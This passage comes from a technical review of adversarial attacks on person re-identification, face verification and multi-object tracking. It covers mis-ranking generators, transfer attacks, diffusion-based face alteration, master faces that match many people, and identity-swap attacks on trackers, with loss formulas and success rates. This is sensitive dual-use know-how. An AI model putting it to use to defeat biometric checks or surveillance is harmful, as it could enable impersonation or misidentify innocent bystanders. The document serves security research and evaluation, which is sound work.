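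The self-metric attack performed as well as the single-guide attack without using a second photograph, so a reference image of the same person adds almost nothing for an attacker who has the model's weights. The same probably holds for gallery images, since the distance between two embeddings is the same in both directions. If so, Bai and colleagues' attacker would still need write access but would not need to know the probe.

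The opposite-direction attack also needs no other image, but it was far weaker and barely worked under cosine similarity. This is probably because the straight path from an embedding to its negative runs through zero, so the attack begins by shortening the embedding, and cosine similarity does not depend on length.

The furthest-negative attack was the strongest. In several columns its score is below chance, meaning that correct images were more likely to be at the bottom of the ranking than they would be in a random order. Used alone, pulling an image towards the furthest person worked better than pushing it away from its own person only at budgets of about 5 or more. Combining the two worked better than either alone at every budget tested. The combination also took little computing time. One graphics card processed all 3,368 probes in 310 seconds, compared with 250 for the self-metric attack.

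Newer convolutional networks have also proved vulnerable to these attacks, and higher accuracy on clean images brought no visible protection. *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports results for undefended networks at a budget of 8. The mAP of a ResNet-101 fell from 86.06 on clean images to 0.23 under the furthest-negative attack and 0.70 under the self-metric attack. The mAP of APNet, an attention network from 2021, fell from 78.52 to 0.72 and 1.00, respectively.

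### A generator that learns to mis-rank

These attacks need the network's gradients for each image because they run a new optimisation each time. In *Transferable, Controllable, and Inconspicuous Adversarial Attacks on Person Re-identification With Deep Mis-Ranking*, Wang, Wang and colleagues instead trained a second network, called a generator, to produce the noise. (They are not the team that attacked trackers with an unusual walking path.) Training the generator requires a re-ID model, but afterwards it can produce the noise for any new image in a single pass.

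Its main training loss is a triplet loss with the roles reversed:

$$L_{mis} = \max\left(0,\ \max_{n}\|f(\hat a)-f(\hat n)\|^2 - \min_{p}\|f(\hat a)-f(\hat p)\|^2 + \Delta\right).$$

Here $\hat a$ is an attacked image, $\hat n$ ranges over attacked images of other people in the training batch, $\hat p$ ranges over attacked images of the same person, and $\Delta$ is a margin. The loss reaches zero only when even the farthest image of another person is closer than the nearest image of the same person. Of three further losses, one pushes images away from their correct class, one trains the generator against a discriminator that learns to distinguish attacked images from clean ones, and one preserves the image's visible structure.

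With a budget of 16 and access to the target, the generator reduced ten re-ID systems on Market-1501 to mAPs between 1.3 and 4.4. AlignedReID's rank-1 accuracy fell from 91.8% to 1.4%. These results depended on the large budget. At a budget of 10, AlignedReID kept a rank-1 accuracy of 24.4% and an mAP of 21.0. The single-guide, self-metric and furthest-negative attacks reduced their ResNet-50 targets to an mAP below 4 with a budget of only 5. A generator has to learn one rule that works for all images, so it probably uses the budget less efficiently than an attack fitted to each image.

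Wang and colleagues also limited how many pixels the generator could change. Changing half of them by the usual amount left a rank-1 accuracy of 39.3%. When they allowed larger changes, a sixteenth of the pixels was enough to reduce it to 8.2%. With an eighth of the pixels, the generator concentrated its changes on the upper body. That may be relevant to attacks with printed clothing, although a printed pattern also has to work despite folds and changing light.

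To test transfer, they trained the generator on AlignedReID and Market-1501 and applied it to other datasets and models. The attack left AlignedReID with an mAP of 6.0 on CUHK03, 14.2 on DukeMTMC-reID and 27.0 on MSMT17, a larger dataset with 15 cameras. When they trained the generator on CUHK03 and applied it to Market-1501, the mAP was 28.2. On Market-1501, the attack on other models left an mAP of 22.9 for PCB, which compares images by body parts, and 13.4 for HACNN.

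When both the model and the dataset changed, the attack seemed to do even better. On CUHK03, PCB's mAP fell to 8.2 and HACNN's to 4.6. Clean scores on CUHK03 are much lower to begin with, but PCB also lost a larger share of its mAP there, 83% compared with 68% on Market-1501. An unfamiliar dataset shouldn't help an attacker, so rankings on CUHK03 are probably easier to upset. Comparing transfer results across target datasets is therefore a poor way to judge which kind of shift is harder for an attack.

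The results for HACNN, a network that uses attention, do not support a general claim about whether attention improves robustness. Bai and colleagues found HACNN more resistant than their baselines and suggested that attention might help. However, they tested it only with attacks built on other networks, so their figures measure how poorly those networks resembled HACNN. Wang and colleagues attacked HACNN directly, reduced its rank-1 accuracy to 0.9%, and suggested that attention might make networks more vulnerable.

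### Training for unseen models and datasets

A generator trained on one model and one dataset may learn to exploit peculiarities of both. Meta-learning tries to prevent this by simulating transfer to other models and datasets during training. Each round makes a trial update to the generator using one dataset or model and tests the updated generator on a different one. It then adjusts the original generator so that the trial update would have worked there too.

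In *Meta Generative Attack on Person Reidentification*, Subramanyam (2023) trained an attack generator against one surrogate model, with trial steps on one dataset and rehearsal on another. He also used a mask to dim the pixels to which the surrogate was most sensitive, so that the generator had to rely on the rest of the image. One experiment used AlignedReID as the surrogate, Market-1501 for the trial steps, MSMT17 for the rehearsal and a perturbation budget of 16.

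| What was new to the attack | Target | Clean mAP | mAP under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | PCB, Market-1501 | 78.5 | 7.4 |
| Model | HACNN, Market-1501 | 75.6 | 4.9 |
| Dataset | AlignedReID, DukeMTMC-reID | 67.8 | 7.7 |
| Model and dataset | PCB, DukeMTMC-reID | 69.9 | 11.8 |
| Model and dataset | HACNN, DukeMTMC-reID | 63.2 | 4.7 |
| Model and dataset | OSNet, DukeMTMC-reID | 70.2 | 15.3 |

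The mis-ranking generator had left AlignedReID with 14.2 on DukeMTMC-reID, nearly twice as much. The rehearsal appears to account for most of the improvement, because the attack was even more effective without the mask on AlignedReID (4.7) and slightly more effective on PCB (11.1).

The choice of surrogate affected HACNN's accuracy under attack more than either technique did. The rehearsed attack reduced HACNN's mAP on DukeMTMC-reID to 43.1 when the surrogate was a plain ResNet-50, and the same kind of attack reduced it to 5.4 when the surrogate was AlignedReID. An attacker can try other surrogates, so HACNN's apparent resistance in Bai and colleagues' tests gives an operator little assurance.

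Attacks were also weaker without labels. Subramanyam tested an attacker who has images but doesn't know which show the same person. An attack built from unlabelled MSMT17 images reduced OSNet's score on Market-1501 from 82.6 to 36.5, compared with 24.5 when labels were available. An attack built from unlabelled Market-1501 images reduced OSNet's score on MSMT17 only from 43.8 to 35.2. A small set of unlabelled street images therefore works poorly for attacking a model trained on a larger, more varied set.

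Bian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Learn Transferable Generative Attack for Person Re-Identification*, varied both the surrogate model and the dataset during rehearsal, using three of each. One of the surrogates was a vision transformer. They erased random patches of the noise during training so that the generator could not rely on a few regions. They also mixed the surrogates' internal statistics to imitate models trained on other data. Their perturbation budget was 8, half of Subramanyam's.

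They also separated two questions that earlier tests had combined: whether the attack had been trained on images like the probes, and whether the target model had. The second matters because an operator may install a model trained in one city on cameras in another. When only the model was new to the attack, average mAP over eight targets fell from 65.0 to 7.7, a loss of 88%. When the dataset was new too, it fell from 76.7 to 23.3, a loss of 70%. When only the datasets were new, the loss was 68%. In these tests, an unfamiliar dataset weakened the attack more than an unfamiliar architecture did.

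When the target model also had to handle images from a dataset it was not trained on, its score fell by only 51%, from 38.0 to 18.5. This does not indicate resistance, because the model already ranked poorly without the attack, and its score under attack was lower than in the previous case.

A generator trained on one surrogate model and one dataset left an average mAP of 45.8 when it attacked a new model and dataset. Ordinary training on all three models and datasets reduced this to 27.6, and meta-learning reduced it to 23.3. About four fifths of the improvement therefore came from extra models and data, which anyone can download, and the rest came from meta-learning.

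### Transformers and vision-language models

Most of these targets are convolutional networks. Many newer re-ID systems use transformers, which divide the image into patches and relate every patch to every other, or start from a vision-language model trained on images paired with text. Bian and colleagues included two transformers, TransReID and PAT, among their eight targets. The average results for these two differ clearly from those for the other six.

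| What was new | Six convolutional networks: clean, attacked, loss | Two transformers: clean, attacked, loss |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 61.7, 4.7, 92% | 75.1, 16.9, 78% |
| Model and dataset | 74.8, 18.0, 76% | 82.5, 39.2, 52% |
| Model and dataset, with a target also new to the images | 32.0, 13.4, 58% | 56.1, 33.7, 40% |

The transformers lost less accuracy in every case, but they were still vulnerable. One of the three surrogates was also a transformer, so unfamiliarity with the architecture alone does not explain the difference. When Bian and colleagues tested that architecture with weights trained on Market-1501, its mAP fell from 86.5 to 38.4, while the simplest convolutional surrogate's fell from 75.5 to 10.8.

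The older transfer attacks do much worse against transformers. Bian and colleagues retrained the mis-ranking generator on one convolutional surrogate with a perturbation budget of 8. Against a new model and dataset, it lowered TransReID's score from 86.6 to 65.2 and PAT's from 78.4 to 63.4, while a ResNet-50 target fell from 85.4 to 46.3. With the three surrogates and three datasets, the same method lowered the two transformers to 47.6 and 48.6. Figures from 2020 for transfer between convolutional networks therefore overstate the danger a single-surrogate attack poses to a transformer, but an attacker can recover much of the difference by adding a transformer surrogate and more data.

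CLIP-ReID, a vision-language re-ID model that adapts the image encoder CLIP, fell from 89.6 to 46.8 mAP and from 95.5% to 53.7% rank-1 accuracy under attack. PASS, a self-supervised model, fell from 92.2 to 15.9 mAP in the same comparison, so a high clean score again did not predict resistance. CLIP-ReID may owe part of its advantage to the choice of surrogates, none of which was a vision-language model. Testing one model with one attack can't separate that effect from a real strength of the design.

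All these transformer results come from transferred attacks. Neither Bian and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues report a white-box attack on a transformer; Zhou and colleagues used a transformer only to generate attacks on other networks. The self-metric and furthest-negative attacks need only a gradient, which a transformer also provides. An operator who deploys a public transformer model should therefore expect low scores under white-box attack until someone measures otherwise, although the near-zero results for ResNet-50 do not establish this for transformers. All the target models predate 2025.

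### From a benchmark ranking to a camera network

White-box attacks reduce scores to near zero across different losses, architectures, distance measures and datasets, so the weakness is general to ranking by learned similarity rather than specific to one design choice. A ranking also has no safety margin comparable to a verification threshold, and a larger gallery contains more people who can be ranked above the true match. Market-1501 has fewer than 20,000 gallery images, while a city's cameras may record that many people in an hour. The benchmarks therefore probably understate how easily an attack can reorder a large gallery.

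In other respects, the benchmarks favour the attacker. These studies all add the perturbation to an image that has already been captured and cropped to show the person, which a pedestrian cannot do. An attacker would have to control the camera, the video link or the database, and could then also delete or replace footage. Transfer attacks still require this access, even though they do not require the model's weights.

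A camera also records a person many times, while the benchmark counts each probe separately. An operator whose first search fails can try another frame, so an attacker would have to alter most of the frames. Operators also look beyond the first result. After Wang and colleagues' attack transferred to PCB on Market-1501, the top image was right for only 31.7% of probes, but the top ten contained a correct image for 53.2%. Checking ten images would help much less after the white-box attack on AlignedReID, which left a correct image in the top ten for only 5.4% of probes.

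Bian and colleagues' results give little reason to rely on video compression to remove faint adversarial noise. Their attack reduced the mAP of a ResNet-50 re-ID system from 83.8 to 24.3, and JPEG compression of the attacked images raised it only to 31.8. The test did not cover the blur, changes of scale and compression across frames found in real video. A working system may also discard matches that are impossible given the time and distance between cameras. This would prevent some false matches but would not restore true matches lost to the attack.

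Nearly all the benchmark scores measure whether the system fails to find the right person. They do not measure how often it ranks a particular innocent person first, which is the error that could harm a bystander. Bai and colleagues show an example ranking with this kind of error, in which a woman's picture retrieves images of men, but give no success rate. The furthest-negative attack pulls each image towards a specific other person, yet Bouniot and colleagues report only the fall in mAP. To decide how much weight to give a match, a police force would need to know how often the attack ranks the chosen person first, and how often that person ranks first without an attack.

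Wang and colleagues claim that their attack works outside the laboratory, and they cite its success on the MSMT17 dataset as proof. MSMT17 covers indoor and outdoor cameras at different times, but it consists of stored images that have already been cropped. Rank-1 accuracy on it under the attack was 35.1%, about half the 67.6% that Subramanyam reports for AlignedReID on clean images. Wang and colleagues also say they fooled a real-world system, but the main paper gives no success rate for that test.

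## Laboratory attacks on face verification

An attack on face verification succeeds only if it moves the similarity score of a pair of images across the operator's threshold. A published success rate therefore depends on the threshold as well as the attack, and several papers do not report the threshold.

### The pair test

Most experiments use Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), which contains 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people. Kilany and Mahfouz put the best accuracy on LFW without an attack above 99.8%. The researcher takes pairs of photographs, often 3,000 of the same person for dodging and 3,000 of different people for impersonation, and should set the threshold for declaring a match at a stated false accept rate. The researcher then uses the gradients of a surrogate model to change one image in each pair, and submits the changed image to other face models. The success rate is the share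 of pairs that end up on the wrong side of the threshold.

Moving the threshold helps one kind of attack and hinders the other. In the earlier example, a genuine pair had a cosine similarity of 0.7 and two strangers had a cosine of 0. Suppose an attack on many such pairs spreads the genuine pairs' cosines evenly between 0 and 0.5, and the strangers' cosines evenly between 0.2 and 0.6.

| Cosine needed for a match | Smallest turn for dodging | Smallest turn for impersonation | Dodging success | Impersonation success |
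|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 29.9° | 14.5° | 50% | 87.5% |
| 0.40 | 20.8° | 23.6° | 80% | 50% |
| 0.55 | 11.1° | 33.4° | 100% | 12.5% |

All three rows use the same attacked images. Without the false accept rate, readers cannot tell whether an attack succeeded because it was strong or because the threshold favored it.

Nazari, Branco and Jourdan (2023), in *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems*, chose a threshold for a false accept rate of 0.1% using only 1,100 pairs of images of different people. At that rate, the system accepts about one of those pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.5%.

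### Why attacks overfit their surrogate

An attack can fit its surrogate, the model it is built on, so closely that it works worse on other models. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, measured this on image classifiers with a budget of 16. A single-step attack built on the network ResNet-50 fooled that network 49.2% of the time and another network, VGG-16, 54.6% of the time. The iterative version fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time but VGG-16 only 36.5%. Adding momentum to the iterative version raised its success rate on VGG-16 to 57.9% without lowering it on ResNet-50.

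Face models may differ for another reason. Li and Shao (2025), in *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples*, computed how strongly each part of a network's middle-layer features affected the similarity of two faces. They call this map the model's attention. The maps differed between models, so noise that disrupts the features one model relies on may leave another model's features largely intact. The maps only illustrate this on example faces, but the transfer rates are consistent with it. Li and Shao tested three groups of four models, using each model in turn as the surrogate for the other three in its group. The table gives the average success of the momentum attack with a budget of 8. The attack always succeeded against the surrogates themselves.

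| How surrogate and target differ | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and training loss | 70.2% | 48.3% |
| Architecture only | 83.2% | 76.6% |
| Training loss only | 96.1% | 80.8% |

A shared architecture seems to help more here than it did in re-ID, where attacks gained no special advantage when transferred between two ResNet-50 networks with different losses. But success rates vary widely around the averages, even among models that share an architecture. Impersonation attacks built on the CosFace model succeeded against the ArcFace model 99.5% of the time and against the SphereFace model only 56.5%. Li and Shao don't state a false accept rate, so some of the variation between targets may come from the targets' thresholds. Attacks on the same target can still be compared.

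Dodging transferred better than impersonation in all three groups, as expected from the geometry of embeddings, but this does not always hold. With MobileFace, a small network for phones, as the surrogate, dodging succeeded on average against 90.8% of pairs and impersonation against 85.7% at a budget of 8. At a budget of 4, the order reversed, with 38.6% for dodging and 50.3% for impersonation. A lenient threshold could explain the reversal, because impersonation then requires rotating the embedding by a smaller angle than dodging does.

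### Remedies for overfitting

The simplest remedy is to vary the input by randomly resizing and padding the image at each step before computing the gradient, so that the noise cannot depend on the exact position of each pixel. Byun, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples through Object-Based Diverse Input*, went further and drew the face on a virtual pillow. They rendered the pillow from random angles in random light and computed the gradient through the renderer. The attack uses the pillow only to build the noise, and its output is an ordinary flat image.

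Li and Shao tried to imitate the attention of other models without having those models. For dodging, their method works in three steps:

1. Run an ordinary momentum attack on the surrogate and keep the image $x_k$ from each step.
2. For each $x_k$, compute how the similarity to the reference image $x_r$ depends on the middle-layer features $h_k$, and add up the results.
3. Start again from the clean image and suppress all the features that mattered at any step.

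In symbols, the second attack minimises

$$L = \sum I \odot h(x^{adv}), \qquad I = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \frac{\partial D(x_k, x_r)}{\partial h_k},$$

where $D$ is the cosine similarity and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. As the first attack disrupts the features that matter most, the surrogate's similarity score comes to depend on others. Li and Shao argue that these shifting maps resemble the maps of other models on clean faces. An ordinary attack follows the shifts and may stop pressing on a feature it attacked earlier, whereas the fixed weights in $I$ keep pressing on all of them.

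The most direct remedy is an ensemble of real surrogates. Li and Shao's results allow a fair comparison of all three remedies on the same two targets, MobileNet-V2 and ShuffleNet-V1, with a budget of 4 throughout. The single surrogate is MobileFace, and the ensemble adds an ArcFace model and a model with ordinary identity loss.

| Attack | Dodging, one surrogate | Dodging, three surrogates | Impersonation, one surrogate | Impersonation, three surrogates |
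|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum only | 42.3% | 57.7% | 54.2% | 67.3% |
| With varied inputs | 48.4% | 61.5% | 58.5% | 70.0% |
| With imitated attention | 47.9% | 62.8% | 58.3% | 71.8% |
| With both | 55.6% | 68.4% | 64.3% | 78.8% |

Adding two more surrogate models helped more than varied inputs and imitated attention combined. Imitated attention alone achieved about a third of the gain from the real models, so it only partly replaces them, but it still helps when the attacker has them. An attacker who can download several face models would therefore benefit more from doing that first.

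Doubling the budget from 4 to 8 had an even larger effect. With one surrogate and momentum only, it raised dodging on these two targets from 42.3% to 91.5%. Almost every method works at the larger budget, so the differences between them nearly vanish. A paper that reports only a budget of 8 or 16 may therefore make a weak method look as good as a strong one. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, some published methods failed to beat established ones under equal conditions.

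The attacker can also train a better surrogate. Yang, Xiao and Yu (2022), in *Boosting the Adversarial Transferability of Surrogate Models with Dark Knowledge*, started with a classifier trained to identify the person in each face image. It also gives small probabilities to everyone else, which indicate who resembles whom. They trained a second network of the same architecture to reproduce all these probabilities instead of only the correct name. To make the probabilities more informative, they pasted rectangles from one face into another during training. They then removed the second network's class layer and used the rest as the surrogate. This training is meant to teach the network features shared by many faces, beyond those that are enough to tell apart the people in its training set.

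A 2025 attack called Diverse Parameters Augmentation extends the same idea from one retrained surrogate to many. It builds a varied ensemble from a single architecture by training copies of the surrogate from both pretrained and random starting weights and keeping intermediate versions. Surrogates can also come from a different face task.

The next table shows the average success rate with and without each remedy. The averages cover three targets for the pillow and four for the retrained surrogate. Each row has its own baseline, which already includes momentum and varied inputs, so success rates are comparable only within a row.

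| Remedy | Dodging, without and with | Budget | Impersonation, without and with | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendering on a pillow | 85.1%, 92.5% | 8 | 58.1%, 71.4% | 16 |
| Surrogate retrained on probabilities | 86.4%, 91.1% | 8 | 66.7%, 73.5% | 8 |
| The same, with mixed faces | 86.4%, 95.3% | 8 | 66.7%, 80.2% | 8 |

Each remedy improved impersonation more than dodging, partly because dodging had less room to improve. Byun and colleagues also gave impersonation twice the budget, but it still succeeded less often than dodging. Neither paper states the false accept rate used for these figures.

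### Redrawing the face

An attacker can drop the perturbation budget and let a generative model redraw part of the face, provided that the result still looks like a photograph. Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026), in *Adv-TGD*, used Stable Diffusion 2.1, a public model that generates pictures by removing noise step by step under the guidance of a text. For each pair of source and target faces, their attack does the following:

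1. It marks the area to change: the region spanned by the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw, plus the pixels to which the surrogates are most sensitive.
2. It compresses the source photograph into a smaller array and adds a fixed amount of noise.
3. The diffusion model removes the noise, and the attack keeps the result only inside the marked area.
4. Three surrogate face models compare the picture with the target's, and the attack adjusts a small set of weights added to the diffusion model.
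5. After 65 rounds of steps 2 to 4, it blends the new face into the original photograph.

The main part of the loss is

$$L_{id} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\ \tau_k + \Delta - s_k\big),$$

where $s_k$ is the cosine similarity between the new face and the target in surrogate $k$, $\tau_k$ is that model's threshold and $\Delta$ is a safety margin. A surrogate stops contributing once it accepts the pair with room to spare. Other terms move the embedding along the line from source to target, penalise any remaining similarity to the source, and keep the face consistent with a short description. A vision-language model writes that description from the target's photograph. One pair takes about 88 seconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

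The test used 1,000 source faces from each of two collections, FFHQ and CelebA-HQ, and five target people per collection. No target model was among the surrogates used to attack it. Each model's threshold gave a false accept rate of 1%.

| Target model | FFHQ, clean | FFHQ, attacked | CelebA-HQ, clean | CelebA-HQ, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 3.2% | 88.8% | 2.1% | 90.6% |
| IRSE50 | 2.2% | 94.6% | 5.6% | 94.8% |
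| FaceNet | 2.1% | 63.4% | 0.8% | 63.4% |
| MobileFace | 4.9% | 95.4% | 13.6% | 96.2% |

On average, 4.3% of the unaltered photographs passed as the target, and 85.9% of the altered ones did. About 1% of the unaltered photographs should pass if the threshold suits these images, but MobileFace accepted 13.6% of the unaltered CelebA-HQ faces. The threshold may have been set on a different collection, or one of the five targets may resemble many other people. Either way, the attack's effect is far larger than the error in the baseline. A 1% false acceptance rate is lenient for a bank or a phone, however, and Ahmadieh and Karimian do not report how many altered faces would pass a stricter threshold.

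It is less clear that the altered photograph still shows the source person, because Ahmadieh and Karimian measure image quality, not identity. Their structural similarity score is 0.981 out of 1, but it covers the whole picture, including a background that the attack hardly changes. Their peak signal-to-noise ratio of 28.18 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about 10 grey levels per pixel. If all of that change fell on a face filling a quarter of the picture, the typical change there would be about 20 levels, whereas noise with a budget of 8 cannot change any pixel by more than 8.

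The method also gives reasons to doubt that the altered face still looks like the same person. It penalises similarity to the source and follows a description of the target. Without the penalty, success against IR152 fell from 91.0% to 84.6% in a smaller test, so making the face less like its owner contributes to the result. Ahmadieh and Karimian describe the jawline, eye shape and skin texture changing to match the target over successive rounds. A face swap would also pass this test, and accepting a good face swap is a different mistake from accepting faint noise. Asking people whether the source and altered photographs show the same person would help to distinguish these mistakes, but the paper reports no such test.

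The distinction may not matter to an attacker who submits a picture to an unattended remote check, but it matters when a clerk compares the applicant with the submitted photograph. It also matters for protecting people from unwanted face recognition, the use Ahmadieh and Karimian propose, since a person who shares a disguised photograph presumably wants friends to recognise it.

### Master faces

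An impersonator may not care which person the system mistakes them for. Such an attacker could try a small set of master faces, images that each match many people, one after another. Researchers usually measure a set's coverage, the share of people in a collection who match at least one of its images.

The false accept rate does not rule out such images, because it is an average over ordinary pairs. Nazari and colleagues used FaceNet with a distance threshold of 1.055, equivalent to a cosine of about 0.44. If everyone's embeddings were at right angles to each other, one point could match at most five people, since the squares of its cosines with perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than 1. Real embeddings are less evenly spread. When $n$ people all have a cosine of $\rho$ with one another, the centre of the group has a cosine of

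$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

with each of them. For a large group this approaches $\sqrt{\rho}$. People with a cosine of 0.2 are far from matching one another, yet the point in the middle has a cosine of 0.447 with every one of them and matches them all.

Nazari and colleagues search for such points directly. They divide the embeddings of the people to be matched into clusters, one for each image they want to produce. An evolutionary search in each cluster runs for 1,000 generations, keeping and varying the 100 best candidate points in each generation. Gradient methods would struggle with this search because the number of matches changes in jumps. Gradient descent then alters a photograph chosen by the attacker until its embedding lies near the chosen point.

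Nine altered photographs of Albert Einstein together matched 57.27% of the 5,749 people in LFW in one run and 58.5% in another. Eighty altered images matched more than 90%. At a false accept rate of 0.1%, an ordinary photograph would match about six people, and nine would match at most 0.9% of the dataset. An earlier method by Shmelkin, Wolf and Friedlander matched 43.82% with nine images under the same conditions, but it generated faces of people who do not exist, so the attacker could not choose whose face to show.

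The images also matched people who weren't included in the search. Ten images built for 2,500 people together matched 60.2% of them and 56.9% of another 2,500. An attacker therefore doesn't need photographs of the intended victims. The best of the nine Einstein images must match at least 6.4% of people, so even for a phone that allows only a few attempts, the risk would be much higher than the stated false accept rate suggests.

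That comparison assumes an attacker who has the phone's model and can submit image files. Nazari and colleagues report only white-box attacks on FaceNet and leave transfer to other models for later work. They describe the changes to the images as almost imperceptible but give no numerical limit on their size in the main text. Their published pseudocode limits each change relative to the current image instead of the original, so as printed it does not limit the total change.

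The same search can match one set of people while avoiding another, by rewarding matches in the first set and penalising matches in the second. Nazari and colleagues mention a company that reportedly used face recognition to keep a lawyer out of its venues because her firm was suing it. Someone in her position would want to match neither herself nor her colleagues. An intruder might want to match any of several employees but nobody on a police list.

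The method works well when the group to avoid is small or the group to match is easy to cover. With 100 people to match and 2,500 to avoid, ten images covered 65.3% of the first group and 5.2% of the second. With 2,500 people in each group, they covered about 51% of the first and 43% of the second, so they were barely selective. A safety margin helped in a test by Nazari and colleagues with 1,000 people to match and 500 to avoid. It kept the points somewhat farther from the second group than the threshold requires.

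| Extra distance from people to avoid | Coverage of people to match | Coverage of people to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 30.2% |
| 3% | 42.3% | 3.0% |
| 4% | 39.5% | 1.5% |
| 6% | 33.7% | 0.4% |

A margin of 3% removes nine tenths of the unwanted matches but less than a quarter of the wanted ones. Without a margin, most of the unwanted matches arise in the second stage, when the altered photograph lands near, but not exactly on, the chosen point.

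### How old the target models are

The attacks from 2025 and 2026 were tested on older face models. FaceNet dates from 2015, SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace from 2017 and 2018, and CurricularFace, the newest named face model in any of these experiments, from 2020. Ahmadieh and Karimian measure their main results on FaceNet, MobileFace and two residual networks of the same generation.

Among these models, the newer ones were not necessarily more resistant. When Li and Shao used surrogates with a different architecture and loss, the momentum attack achieved impersonation against FaceNet in 29.1% of cases and against the newer ArcFace in 40.4%. Of the three models Byun and colleagues targeted, CurricularFace was the easiest to dodge, with a success rate of 97.2% using ordinary varied inputs. Their surrogate was an ArcFace network with a similar residual architecture, and that similarity probably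 mattered more than the model's age.

The named targets in these experiments include no transformers. In other tasks, transformers resist noise from convolutional surrogates better than convolutional networks do. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark of image classifiers, the momentum attack fooled VGG-16 57.9% of the time but four transformers only 14.5% to 28.1% of the time. GRA, another gradient-based method in the benchmark, raised the 14.5% rate to 46.3%. Re-ID transformers also lost less accuracy than convolutional networks. A transformer-based face model may therefore withstand the single-surrogate attacks described here better than FaceNet or ArcFace did, but that advantage would probably shrink if attackers had a similar model to use as a surrogate.

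## Laboratory attacks on multi-object tracking

An attacker can corrupt three parts of a tracker's data: the detector's boxes, the motion model's predicted positions, and the embeddings that some trackers compare. Errors in any of them can produce the same wrong identity number, so a high success rate alone does not show which part failed. Only attacks on the embeddings test the learned similarity metric that tracking shares with re-ID and face verification.

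Trackers also keep the track of a vanished object, typically for 30 frames, and reuse its old number if it returns, according to *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2021). Hiding someone for a few frames therefore achieves little. Wang and colleagues, who attacked trackers with an unusual walking path, cite an earlier estimate that an attack on the detector must succeed at least 98% of the time over 60 consecutive frames to affect tracking.

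### Attacks on detection

An attacker who controls the video for long enough can still ruin tracking by attacking only the detector. *Adversarial Tracking* (Wu, Chan et al., 2026) showed this in CARLA, a driving simulator. Noise with a budget of 8 made the YOLOv3 detector fill 300 consecutive frames with small false boxes. Four trackers used these boxes: SORT and OC-SORT, which ignore appearance, and DeepSORT and StrongSORT, which compare embeddings.

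Their measures included HOTA, a score from 0 to 100 based on the square root of detection accuracy times association accuracy. Without an attack, the four trackers scored between 53.5 and 56.2. Under attack they scored between 14.9 and 17.0, so whether a tracker used embeddings made almost no difference. The worst MOTA was −772.6%, which means almost nine errors for every true object. With the newer detector YOLOv4, the attack reduced HOTA to between 25.1 and 26.9.

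A single noise pattern applied to all frames did less damage. YOLOv3 labeled most of the resulting false boxes "bird" and YOLOv4 labeled most of them "chair", so a system that tracks only vehicles would discard them.

The damage largely ends when the attack stops. In *BankTweak*, Shin, Kang and colleagues (2024) attacked five frames and scored tracking only on the others. DeepSORT's IDF1 was 79.8 without an attack. It fell to 78.9 after an attack that hides objects and to 74.5 after Daedalus, which floods the frame with false boxes.

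### Attacks on motion prediction

Two other attacks use the detector to mislead the motion model, so that the error lasts longer. Tracker hijacking, from 2020, erases the true box and draws a false one slightly further along in a wrong direction. The Kalman filter then estimates a false velocity, and when the attack stops, the real object is too far from its predicted position to rejoin its track. The F&F attack, from 2023, erases the true box and surrounds it with false ones, typically four. These start new tracks, and the tracker later assigns the real object to one of them.

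Hijacking and F&F both depend on the motion check that rejects distant matches. Shin and colleagues relaxed this check and found that the trackers recovered much of the accuracy they had lost to F&F and lost little on clean video. With the check fully relaxed, F&F still lowered DeepSORT's IDF1 from 79.8 to 72.0, but StrongSORT's only from 75.4 to 74.3. Wang and colleagues describe F&F as ineffective against advanced trackers that use appearance, which fits the StrongSORT result better than DeepSORT's.

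### When a change of appearance swaps two identities

In a simple example, a tracker matches two people to two tracks, weighting motion and appearance costs at 0.5 each. Each correct match has a motion cost of 0.4 and an appearance cost of 0.2, while each wrong match has a motion cost of 0.5 and an appearance cost of 0.8. The total weighted cost is 0.6 for the correct assignment and 1.3 for the swapped one, so the tracker assigns each person to the correct track. An attack on both people's embeddings then swaps the appearance costs of the correct and wrong matches.

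| Situation | Correct assignment | Swapped assignment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close together, no attack | 0.6 | 1.3 | Correct |
| Close together, both people's embeddings altered | 1.2 | 0.7 | Identities swap |
| Close together, one person's embedding altered | 0.9 | 1.0 | Correct |
| Far apart, both people's embeddings altered | 0.9 | 1.2 | Correct |

In the last row, the motion cost is 0.1 for a correct match and 1.0 for a wrong one. The same change in appearance now fails because position outweighs it. In general, with a weight of $\lambda$ on motion, the attack on both people succeeds when

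$$\lambda\,(m_{wrong} - m_{correct}) < (1-\lambda)\,(a_{correct} - a_{wrong}),$$

where $m$ and $a$ are the motion and appearance costs after the attack. In DeepSORT's tests $\lambda$ was 0, so its motion check would be the only obstacle to a swap between distant people.

The third row applies to an attacker who can alter only their own appearance. If one person is made to look like the other, who is unchanged, the appearance costs have the same total for both assignments, so motion determines which one the tracker chooses. Swapping two people near each other may therefore require changing the appearance of both, which is harder than moving one embedding past a face verification threshold.

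### The tracklet-switch attack

Lin and colleagues attacked pairs of pedestrians who overlap in the image, where motion is least useful for telling them apart. Their main target was FairMOT, whose network has two branches. One produces a heat map whose peaks mark people's centres, and the other produces a 512-number embedding at each location. FairMOT combines motion and appearance costs in a weighted sum and stores each track's appearance as a running average.

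The first part of the attack is the push-pull loss. For each person $k$ in the pair, let $f_k$ be the embedding in the current frame, $a_k$ the average stored for that person's track, and $k'$ the other person. The attack minimises

$$L_{pp} = \sum_{k}\big[\cos(a_k, f_k) - \cos(a_{k'}, f_k)\big].$$

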